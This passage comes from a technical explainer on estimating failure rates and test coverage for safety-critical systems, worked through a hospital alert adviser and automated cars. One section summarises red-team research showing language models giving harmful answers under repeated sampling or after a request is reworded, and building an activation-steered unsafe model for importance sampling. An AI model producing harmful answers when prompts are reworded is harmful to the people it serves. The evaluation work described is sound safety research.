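A simulated failure matters only if the simulator resembles the real setting closely enough. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check of this resemblance for simulators used to test automated cars. Evaluators run a limited number of scenarios in the real world and comparable ones in the simulator, then estimate the failure rate from each. They decide in advance how far apart the two estimates may be and how confident they want to be that the difference stays within that limit.

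In their worked example, the real car has 17 near misses in 500 runs, a rate of 3.4%. The simulator produces 45 in 2,000, or 2.25%. The evaluators will accept a difference of up to 0.02, or 2 percentage points, and require 95% confidence. The observed difference is 1.15 points, which looks acceptable, but both rates are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.034 × 0.966 ÷ 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0088

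or about 0.9 points. On a normal curve centred on the observed difference, 83% of the area lies within 2 points of zero. That is less than 95%, so the simulator fails the check.

The evaluators first try more simulated runs. With 102 near misses in 4,000 runs, the figure rises to 91%, which is still too low. More simulation can't remove the uncertainty from having only 500 real runs or correct an inaccurate simulator, so they improve the simulator and run it 2,000 times again. This time it produces 58 near misses, or 2.9%, and passes at slightly over 95%.

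Passing doesn't prove the simulator right, because two rates can agree even if the failures behind them have different causes. Late calls on a real ward might happen because nurses are busy, while those in the simulator happen because readings are missing. A developer who used the simulator to reduce late calls would then work on the missing readings, which would not address the delays on the ward.

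The check is weakest where failures are rare. The hospital tolerates fewer than one dangerous omission in 10,000 decisions. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 500 real decisions would contain no omissions about 95% of the time, and a simulator that could never produce an omission would match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also that the normal curve is a poor approximation when there are so few failures. A tolerance of 2 percentage points would be too wide to be useful here, since it is 200 times the rate in the claim.

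Repeatedly checking a simulator against the same real data further weakens the check, just as repeated use makes a hidden test set less reliable, so each new version of the simulator should be checked against new real data.

A simulator that has passed can also make results look more precise than they are. In the last part of the example, the evaluators run it 50,000 times and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. That interval describes the simulator, and the extra simulation does not narrow the range of true rates compatible with the 500 real runs, which is about 1.8% to 5.0%. To rely on the narrower interval, the evaluators would need separate evidence that the simulator represents the causes of failure correctly. Zhao and colleagues suggest evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development. For a ward, the evaluators would need to include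 evidence that the simulated nurses respond to advice as real ones do.

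## Measuring how much of the operating range a test set covers

The hospital can now build cases from incidents, ordinary charts and generators, and it needs to know what they leave out. How much of the operating range they cover depends on the measure, so the same cases can score very differently. A first batch of 12 cases might score like this:

| Measure | What the evaluators count | Result |
|---|---|---|
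| Listed conditions | Conditions on a written list that appear in at least one case | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Parameter ranges | Intervals of the pulse, ten beats wide, that contain at least one case | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Combinations | Pairs of values of ten yes-or-no factors that occur together in at least one case | 153 of 180 (85%) |
| Similarity | Past reviews that closely resemble at least one case | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) |

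These percentages describe the cases and not the adviser, which could fail all 12 without changing any of them.

Coverage is easiest to understand when it is measured against a list of scenario classes. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), on test drives of automated cars, divides the number of scenario classes observed by the number the classification allows. It also counts how often each class occurred and names the missing ones, which is more useful than the ratio to someone writing the next test case.

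*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review of measures for automated driving, sorts them by whether they give a percentage and whether 100% is achievable in practice. Some common figures don't measure coverage because they can't be turned into a percentage. The number of kilometres driven has no upper limit, and nobody knows the total number of failures there are to find.

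Measuring similarity requires a definition of the distance between two situations. The review by de Gelder and colleagues describes three. Evaluators can compare the values of a few parameters, which is easy but doesn't account for whether a difference matters. They can compare the whole course of events, but a long uneventful evening may then outweigh the one hour that matters. They can also compare features that experts consider important, but the result then depends on how well the experts chose. Under all three definitions, a situation that was never recorded can't lower the coverage score.

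### How the choice of intervals changes the score

A pulse can take any value in a range, so evaluators divide the range into intervals and count the intervals that contain at least one case. The range runs from 40 to 159 beats per minute, and the 12 cases have pulses of 58, 66, 72, 74, 78, 84, 86, 92, 104, 108, 118 and 126.

| Width of each interval | Intervals with a case | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
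| 40 beats | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| 20 beats | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| 10 beats | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| 5 beats | 11 of 24 | 46% |

A supplier could raise the score from 46% to 100% by using wider intervals, without adding a case. Wide intervals can also hide a failure. If the adviser goes wrong only for pulses from 110 to 115, none of the 12 cases will reveal it, although three of them fall in the interval from 100 to 119.

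Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, acknowledge that dividing a range into intervals introduces an error in where a car appears to pass and fail. They propose acceptance criteria that account for both coverage and the variance introduced by the division. More simply, the hospital could place the cuts where the right decision or the adviser's behaviour is likely to change, such as at the alert threshold, and test both sides of each cut. It should fix the intervals before it counts anything and publish them with the score.

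Scoring each measurement separately can also hide missing combinations. A test set may include a pulse of 126 and a blood pressure of 85, but never in the same patient.

### Covering combinations of factors

Nurses can't judge all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, but six cases are enough to include every pair of values. In this example, the patient needs escalation in all six:

| Factor | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
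|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old blood-pressure reading | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Late blood result | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Fever | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Recent surgery | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Aged over 80 | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes |
| Night shift | – | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Temporary nurse | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Other alarms sounding | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
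| Another patient's reading in the chart | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Beta-blocker | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |

Test 1 contains none of the factors, so it covers the case where both factors in a pair are absent, for every pair. Each factor appears in three of the other five tests, and no two factors appear in the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five must overlap, so every pair of factors occurs together at least once. Because the two groups differ, each factor also occurs at least once without the other.

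These tests cover 100% of the pairs and less than 1% of the 1,024 cases, and they can miss a failure that occurs only when three factors combine. Suppose the adviser can recognize an infection from any one of three signs: the blood pressure, a blood test or the pulse. It fails only when the last blood-pressure reading is old, the blood result is late and a beta-blocker hides the fast pulse. Any two of these factors occur together in at least one test, but all three never do, so the adviser passes every test. The same gap exists for 30 of the 120 trios of factors. Covering every combination of three values would take 12 well-chosen tests.

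Software testers call such a set a covering array. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method rests on the assumption that most failures involve only a few factors. The evidence for this comes mainly from conventional software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most of the failures NIST studied between 1999 and 2004, and progressively fewer involved three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* adds that no failures involving more than six factors have been found since. NIST therefore considers testing pairs alone inadequate and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors.

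It is less clear that the same pattern holds for learned models. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four small vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures. They altered the picture in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and the wording in 20 ways, then tried all 400 combinations. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, correctly answered 540 and 658 questions respectively in the original form and under all 40 single alterations. They got 29% and 26% of these questions wrong under at least one combination, even though they failed only about one combined test in 200.

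Wan and Wang then checked how many of the vulnerable questions a tester would find with 25 combined tests per question:

| How the tester chooses the 25 combinations | Vulnerable questions found (Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| Covering array for all pairs | 53–57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | about 80% |

The covering arrays did poorly because they pair each kind of picture change with each kind of wording change only once, at one of 16 combinations of strength. The failures depended on the strengths, and the strongest changes were not always the ones that caused them.

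Picture questions are very different from ward decisions, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages won't carry over. The hospital can still use the idea in the third row of the table. If it has kept case-by-case results for version 3.1 of the adviser, it can start testing version 3.2 with the combinations that caused trouble before, and use a covering array for the rest.

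Some evaluators combine several measures into one number. *WM-Cov* (2026), on simulated driving, uses a weighted average of single-category coverage and pair coverage. With equal weights, a test set scores 80% if it covers every category but only 60% of the pairs, and also if it covers 80% of the categories and 80% of the pairs. The hospital would need to add different cases in each situation, so it should report the two figures separately.

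### Comparing the cases with the operating range and with the data

A test set can match the written operating range and still leave out much of what happens on the ward. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, a paper on automated driving, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask separately whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operating range and whether they cover all relevant aspects of the driving data they came from.

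They answer the first question with tags, which are labels such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Each scenario belongs to a category, such as another car cutting in, and can have several tags. If *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, and the evaluators want at least *n* of each, then

coverage = sum of min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) over all tags and categories ÷ (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)

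The hospital could use this formula unchanged. Suppose it wants ten cases for each combination of category (infection or bleeding) and tag (day or night). It has 35 infections by day, 12 infections by night, 4 bleeds by day and none by night. The formula caps each count at ten, so the extra daytime infections don't make up for the missing bleeds at night. The counts become 10, 10, 4 and 0, and coverage is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%.

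De Gelder and colleagues tried their measures on drone recordings of traffic at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as if it were the automated car, and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 tags, coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. The rarest combination occurred 12 times, so coverage falls below 100% once *n* exceeds 12. All 18 tags describe other vehicles and their movements, so the score does not measure coverage of rain or darkness.

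For the second question, they measured how much of the recorded time fell within at least one scenario and found that about 75% did. In the remaining time, there was either no other vehicle or none doing anything that matched a category. They point out that adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%. Two categories as broad as "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" would also reach 100%, but would capture almost nothing of interest. They also measured coverage of the surrounding vehicles, which was complete only for vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead.

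Raising one of the two scores tends to lower the other. Adding narrow categories helps to account for more of the data, but each new category needs its own examples with every tag.

The hospital's four situation classes have the same weakness as the broad road categories. Every review that isn't ambiguous or deteriorating counts as routine, so the classes cover 100% of the ward's decisions by definition. The hospital would learn more if a review counted as routine only when it met written conditions, and someone read the reviews that fit no class.

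#### Labelling at scale

Labels have to be assigned before they can be counted. For *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Stanford University and the driverless-vehicle company Nuro trained a small model to label 90,000 driving scenes. A larger vision-language model first learned to label scenes with 68 types of conflict, such as a car turning across another's path. The small model then learned to reproduce those labels from data that the car's own software had already computed.

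| Labeller | Time per scene | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10–15 minutes | used as the reference |
| Large model | 69.4 seconds | 0.84 |
| SCOUT | 7.3 seconds | 0.80 |

The F1 score combines the share of a labeller's positive labels that are correct with the share of real conflicts that it finds, and a perfect labeller scores 1. The reference labels are less reliable than they appear in the table, because a mostly automated program designed by experts produced them. SCOUT also applies only the labels on its list, and the list omits single-vehicle accidents, such as running off the road.

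False labels can badly distort a coverage score. If a model wrongly finds a condition in 1% of the charts that lack it, it will mislabel an average of four in 400 such charts, and the evaluators will count the condition as covered. A hospital that uses a model to label its charts should have a clinician confirm the cases in every class that has only a few.

#### ISO 34505

ISO 34505, *Road vehicles* (2025), is the international standard for this work in driving. It sets out how to evaluate scenarios, extend them into test cases and assess the results. It applies to cars that drive themselves at least part of the time (Level 3 and above), so a decision-support system on a hospital ward is outside its scope, though the hospital could use the same procedure.

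The standard requires developers to specify the relevant range of scenarios, make sure the scenarios are realizable, and relate them to the system's requirements, its operating range and the objectives of the test. After the tests, developers must compare what they specified with what they ran, and assess how likely the tested situations are in reality. The standard bases coverage of the requirements, the operating range and the test criteria only on test cases that developers have executed.

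Unlike most of the clauses around it, the clause on coverage contains recommendations rather than requirements. A developer claiming compliance must meet each requirement or justify the exception, but does not have to follow the recommendations, so a purchaser who wants a particular coverage figure should put it in the contract.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

All of these measures need a list to count against. Statisticians can also estimate how much is missing from the list, using the types that have turned up only once. Suppose two nurses sort 1,000 randomly chosen reviews into detailed types, and 40 of the types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next review is of a new type is

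number of types seen once ÷ number of records = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

This is because 40 of the 1,000 records, or 4%, have a type that doesn't appear among the other 999. The next record should therefore have about a 4% chance of having a new type.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply this idea to the use of AI systems and split a system's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − *B*) × accuracy on well-supported types + *B* × accuracy on the others

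where *B* is the share of use that falls in poorly supported types. If *B* is 4% and the adviser is right 99% of the time on the types in the test set, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 95% to 99%. The hospital's claim is much stricter than that. If the adviser made a dangerous omission in just one in 400 decisions of new types, those failures alone would reach the limit of 1 in 10,000.

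The estimate depends heavily on how finely the evaluators divide the types. Pal and colleagues sorted 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors into 14 activities, then into 44 states by adding the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Each finer division put a larger share of the same recordings in poorly supported states. If the hospital counted all patients as a single type, it would have no unseen types left to find.

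Pal and colleagues sorted a public sample of 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code and found that about 95% of the probability fell in codes with fewer than five admissions. They calculated this figure from the observed frequencies, without the Good–Turing correction, so it describes how thinly the 275 admissions were spread over many codes. It does not mean that 95% of future patients would have a new diagnosis, and the calculation cannot estimate that share because it always gives unseen codes a probability of zero.

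#### How long it takes to see every type

Even if all types are equally common, finding every one takes longer than most people expect. With 100 types, the first record is always new. Once the evaluators have found half the types, the next new one takes two records on average, and the last one takes 100. The average total is

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 records

The first 50 types take only about 69 of these, so a collection can look nearly complete long before it is.

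Types are not equally common on a ward. If one type makes up 1 in 10,000 decisions, the evaluators will need 10,000 random records on average to see it once. This is another reason for the hospital to search its logs for rare events and to generate cases, even though cases obtained this way can't go into the Good–Turing estimate, which requires a random sample.

### A dangerous type inside the routine class

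The estimate also fails when the evaluators don't recognize a type as different. Suppose some patients take high doses of steroids, which can suppress the usual signs of infection, so they have no fever and their readings are steady. The only warning is a nurse's free-text note that the patient has become confused. The panel would accept only escalation, but the adviser doesn't process free text and always recommends carrying on.

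These patients make up 0.05% of decisions, or 50 a year. The hospital's sorting rules use vital signs, so they count as routine. The chance that a random set of 400 cases contains none of them is

(1 − 0.0005)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

If the test set misses them, the adviser may pass every case even though its failure rate from this type alone is 5 in 10,000, five times the claimed rate.

Trying to improve coverage of the list can make a test set more likely to miss the steroid patients. A random set of 400 has only about a one-in-three chance of including any patient from the rarest class, rapid deterioration with conflicting data. The evaluators might therefore take 100 cases from each of the four classes, which guarantees 100% coverage of the list. But the set then has only 100 routine cases, and the chance of missing the steroid patients rises to about 95%.

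A larger random sample would help, but the hospital would need about 6,000 cases for a 95% chance of including even one such patient. That patient's case would also have to reach a grader who reads the note. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't reflect this gap, because the nurses who sort the records by vital signs file every steroid patient under a type they have already seen hundreds of times.

The hidden factor here is a combination of a drug and a note, neither of which was on the list of ten factors. Full coverage of a list is evidence only about the factors on it, so even running all 1,024 combinations of those ten would have tested the drug and note together only by chance.

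### Using coverage to choose the next cases

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If the test set contains no bleeding patients at night, the hospital knows it has not tested that case. An empty cell in the table can mean that the combination is impossible, that it lies outside the operating range, or that nobody has written the case yet. De Gelder and colleagues cite a car cutting in on a single-lane road, which is so unlikely that insisting on 100% coverage would waste effort. Someone should record the reason for each empty cell, and a second person should check the ones marked impossible.

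The remaining gaps show which cases still need to be written. The hospital can rank them by how often each situation occurs and how much harm a failure would do, as Pal and colleagues suggest in a weighted version of their measure. Bleeding at night would then come before a mild fever on a weekday afternoon, even if both cells are empty. Measuring coverage also helps save money, because evaluators can drop the thirty-fifth daytime infection if it doesn't differ from the others in any way that matters.

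The list also needs testing. The hospital could set aside 30 incidents while it writes the list, and then have a clinician decide what made each one difficult. If the main difficulty in six of them isn't on the list, a test set with 100% coverage would still have missed it in a fifth of the incidents. Adding the six missing items lowers the coverage score until someone writes cases for them. This drop is a sign of progress, so a manager who rewards the team for high coverage would discourage it from improving the list.

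## Calculating what failure rate the results can support

The hospital can't use a coverage score to determine whether its adviser makes fewer than one dangerous omission per 10,000 decisions. For that, the evaluators need the failure probability per scenario, which is the chance that the adviser fails on a scenario drawn at random from the usage distribution. They can estimate it, or at least put a limit on it, if they know how many cases they ran, how they chose them and how many failed.

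### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the adviser fails on a share *p* of decisions. It handles one random case correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent random cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the evaluators run *n* cases and see no failure, they can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean result became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

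Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models and credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalized it in 1983.

To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 random cases (exactly 29,956) without a dangerous omission. It makes that many decisions in less than four months. If it tested only 400 cases and found no dangerous omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 75 in 10,000. Many safety tests of AI models are about that small. If a model passes all 520 harmful requests in a set, the limit is 0.57%, and a set of 313 has about a 73% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000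 requests. Engineers have long tested mechanical and electrical products this way, allowing no failures, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024). Showing 90% reliability with 90% confidence takes only 22 runs without a failure.

The "95% confidence" in such a result means that an adviser with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on how good the adviser was expected to be before the test.

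If the adviser fails during the test, the hospital needs more cases to support the same limit:

| Dangerous omissions in the test | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The evaluators have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 30,000 cases but extend the test to 47,400 after a single omission, an adviser whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

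A zero-failure test can also fail a system that meets the claim. An adviser that makes one omission in 20,000 decisions has half the failure rate the claim allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an omission. In its planning example, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes a true failure rate of about half the limit. It calculates the interval as the observed rate ± *z* × √(rate ÷ *n*), where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With this assumption and formula, the hospital would need about 77,000 cases and should expect three or four omissions among them.

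### What the bound takes for granted

The calculation holds only under four assumptions, each of which can fail on a hospital ward: the evaluators drew the cases at random from actual use, the cases are independent, the grades are correct, and the system stayed the same.

When cases are drawn at random from actual use, the bound also covers situations that nobody thought to list, because they turn up in the sample as often as they do in use. A set of 30,000 cases that clinicians picked for being difficult would not support such a bound, and a random sample from the surgical wards would not support it either if the claim also covers medical wards.

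The reviews are unlikely to be independent, because nurses review the same patient many times. Suppose the 30,000 reviews come from 3,000 patients, with ten reviews each. If the adviser either handles all of a patient's reviews correctly or fails on all of them, the hospital has in effect tested 3,000 cases, and the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. Real reviews fall between this extreme and full independence. A common correction divides the number of reviews by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of reviews per patient and *r* is the correlation between them. With ten reviews per patient and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 reviews are equivalent to about 16,000 independent ones. Taking one review per patient would avoid the problem, as long as patients with long stays keep their proper weight.

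Grading errors matter more as failures become rarer. If the panel overlooks a fifth of the dangerous omissions, a clean result from 30,000 cases supports a limit of 1.25 in 10,000, and the hospital needs 37,500 cases to support its claim of 1 in 10,000. If the panel wrongly reports one omission in every 10,000 correct recommendations, a perfect adviser will appear to fail at the claimed limit. Preparing the reference answers also takes time. Five clinicians who each spend five minutes on each of 30,000 cases will need 12,500 hours in total.

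The records also have to show the type of each error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that monitors an automated car and decides whether to intervene, much as the adviser decides whether to recommend escalation. Some logs record that the software was wrong but not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a needed intervention. The paper shows that an assessor who tries to interpret such logs cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Its analysis leaves out errors in the reference answers, which would add to the uncertainty.

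The assumption that the system stays unchanged is the easiest to check, and perhaps also the easiest to violate. If the supplier replaces the underlying model after 20,000 of 30,000 cases, the hospital has 20,000 results for one system and 10,000 for another.

### Adding up the situation classes

Evaluators who have sorted their cases into situation classes can combine the results in a weighted sum. In the notation of the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, the overall failure probability is

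θ = θ₁ × Op₁ + θ₂ × Op₂ + … + θₙ × Opₙ

where θᵢ is the failure rate within a class and Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in it. Suppose the hospital runs 100 random cases from each of its four classes and finds two dangerous omissions, both in the rarest class:

| Situation class | Share of use | Omissions in 100 cases | Estimated omissions per 10,000 decisions overall | Upper limit for the class alone, per 10,000 decisions overall |
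|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 0 | 0 | 266 |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Rapid deterioration | 0.9% | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Rapid deterioration with conflicting data | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The estimate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000, which is a fifth of the hospital's limit. Dividing two omissions by 400 cases would have given 500 in 100,000, because that calculation counts the rarest class as a quarter of the work.

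The estimate of 2 in 100,000 is below the limit, but it depends on the test having found no failures in the routine class. A hundred cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3% in that class. Since routine cases make up nine-tenths of all decisions, that rate would put overall failures at more than 250 times the limit. Clinicians may be right to think 3% absurd for routine patients, but the claim would then rest on their judgement rather than the test.

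Moving cases from one class to another doesn't solve the problem, because at least one class always gets no more than its proportional share of the *n* cases, and the failures could all be in that class. The upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is therefore hardly ever lower than 3 ÷ *n*. To bring that limit down to 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 27,000 cases from the routine class alone.

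Each class's share of decisions is also uncertain. Based on the 2,000 reviews that two nurses sorted, the rarest class could make up anywhere from 0.01% to 0.36% of decisions. If its share and its failure rate were both at the top of their ranges, this class alone would produce about 2.2 omissions per 10,000 decisions, and the claim would be false.

Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos (2023), in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, use a similar sum for cars, but multiply the frequency of each kind of scenario by its expected harm. The total is an upper limit if the categories overlap, because some scenarios are then counted twice. They also warn against testing only situations that look critical, because a situation that is ordinary for one system may be dangerous for one designed differently. Their frequencies come from recorded driving. The Dutch data contain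 2,195 examples of a car cutting in, but the German data contain only 161, too few for firm conclusions about how the countries differ. The method carries over to the ward, except that the harm from an omission also depends on whether the nurse notices it.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a more general way to test dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correct for it. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of case *x* in actual use and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

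(1 ÷ *n*) × sum of [*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*) over the *n* test cases

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the adviser fails and 0 if it doesn't. A failure on a case that the test made 250 times as common as it really is counts for one two-hundred-and-fiftieth of a failure. The weighted sum above is a simple version. The rarest class made up 0.1% of use but 25% of the test, so each of its failures has a weight of 0.004, and 2 × 0.004 ÷ 400 is again 2 in 100,000.

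Sampling heavily from rare classes can greatly reduce the number of cases needed to find failures there. If the adviser fails on 2% of the rarest class, 1,000 cases from that class will contain about 20 failures. Evaluators who sampled at random would need about a million cases to see as many from that class. The reduction applies only to failures in the kinds of cases the evaluators sampled heavily.

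Errors in the weights directly affect the estimate. If the rarest class really makes up 0.36% of decisions, the correct estimate is 3.6 times as high. Running more cases with the wrong weights makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. A kind of case that the test can never produce is a more serious problem, because no weight can make up for its absence. If the generator never creates a patient on high-dose steroids, the estimate leaves out the risk for such patients.

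Cases that are common in use but rare in the test have large weights, which make the estimate unstable. In the 400-case test, a routine case has a weight of 3.6, so one omission in a routine case would raise the estimate from 0.2 to about 90 per 10,000. Evaluators can limit the weights by drawing part of the test from ordinary use. If a tenth of the cases are drawn this way, no weight can exceed ten, and every kind of patient seen in ordinary use has some chance of selection.

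In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure how often a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

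The weights in that study are more trustworthy than the hospital's, because software can calculate the probability of a given answer under both versions of the model, whereas nobody can calculate the probability of a given patient arriving on the ward. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, which a commercial supplier may refuse, and its results are affected by any mistakes the automated judge makes in deciding which answers are harmful.

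Angell and colleagues also show why a single good answer proves little about an adviser that runs on a language model. When they took only Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Rewording one request raised the chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from less than one in a million to 19%. In a random sample of charts, one run per chart is still enough for an unbiased overall rate. But if the hospital wants to know whether the adviser reliably catches one kind of patient, it has to run the same chart many times and vary the wording of the notes.

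### Random testing compared with testing by class

Evaluators also test to find faults for the supplier to repair. Zhao and colleagues (2025) adapt a model from software engineering to determine which way of choosing test cases leaves the system safer. In the model, the system has one fault, which causes a failure with probability *q* on a random scenario. If any test triggers the fault, the developers remove it completely without introducing another. Otherwise, the failure rate stays at *q*.

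After *t* random tests, the fault remains with probability (1 − *q*)ᵗ, so the expected failure rate is

*q* × (1 − *q*)ᵗ

With *q* = 0.001 and 1,000 tests, this comes to 0.00037.

Now suppose the testers divide the operating range into ten classes and run 100 tests in each. The fault lies entirely within one class, and the tests within that class follow the frequencies of actual use. If the class makes up a share *s* of use, a test there triggers the fault with probability *q* ÷ *s*. The 900 tests in the other classes can't find it, so the expected failure rate is

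*q* × (1 − *q* ÷ *s*)¹⁰⁰

| Share of use in the faulty class | Chance that one test there triggers the fault | Expected failure rate after testing by class | After random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.00000003 | 0.00037 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.00037 | 0.00037 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.00082 | 0.00037 |

Testing by class is therefore far better when the fault lies in a rare class and worse when it lies in a common one. For common classes, the sentence after the paper's equation 13 wrongly gives testing by class the lower expected failure rate. The paper reverses the inequality there, which makes that rate higher.

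The failure rate of 0.00037 is an average of two possible outcomes, not the rate of any actual system. Random testing finds the fault about 63% of the time, which leaves a failure rate of zero. It misses the fault about 37% of the time, which leaves a rate of 0.001, ten times the hospital's limit.

Assuming perfect repair is optimistic for a learned model, because retraining can leave part of a fault in place or create another one elsewhere. If each repair removes only 90% of the failures, testing by class leaves a rate of about 0.0001 in the 1% example, more than 3,000 times the figure in the table. Testing by class is still better than random testing, which leaves about 0.00043, but the quality of the repair now limits the result.

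The hospital doesn't know in advance whether its adviser's worst fault is in a rare class or a common one, so it could reasonably spend part of its budget on each method while the supplier is still making repairs. Once the version is final, the hospital needs a fresh random sample to estimate the failure rate.

### Very low failure rates

Engineers want failure rates much lower than 1 in 10,000 for aircraft controls or nuclear protection systems. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* explained why testing alone can't establish such low rates. Their core argument, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) summarize it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, is that sufficient confidence would take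 an infeasible amount of failure-free operation.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the rule of three to calculate that a program needs about three billion runs without a failure to support a limit of one failure in a billion runs. If the target were one failure in a billion hours, the test would take three billion hours of operation, or more than 340,000 years. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the test, but the evaluators would still need three billion hours of realistic, independent conditions and a way to recognize every failure.

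Past success also predicts less than people tend to expect. If an assessor initially treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, the chance that a system with *k* clean decisions will make another *m* without a failure is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*k* + *m* + 1). After 30,000 clean decisions, the adviser has about a 50% chance of making another 30,000 without a failure, and a 23% chance of getting through a full year of 100,000 decisions without one.

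Mathematical proof can reduce the amount of testing. If developers prove that a program can't fail except in a region that makes up a share *w* of use, evaluators need to sample only from that region, and the number of runs falls by a factor of 1 ÷ *w*. This would save the hospital little testing. A simple rule that always recommends escalation for patients below a certain blood pressure provably prevents dangerous omissions for them, but they account for a small share of decisions. Extending the rule to most of the ward would mean calling a doctor for almost everyone.

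The best-known figures for automated driving come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

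The figure rises to about 5 billion miles if some deaths occur and the manufacturer wants to show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. Such counts typically vary by about seven through chance alone, so a shorter test couldn't reliably show the difference. A hospital would have the same difficulty showing that its adviser was slightly better than nurses alone.

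### Counting evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car from before its first mile. In a Bayesian calculation, the assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. The usual objection is that few people can honestly state a complete prior. When a test produces few or no failures, the details they invent to complete it can determine the result.

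In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system meets a demanding engineering goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result.

Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and *p* the higher failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. (Here θ is a degree of confidence and no longer a failure rate.) After *n* cases without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least

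θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

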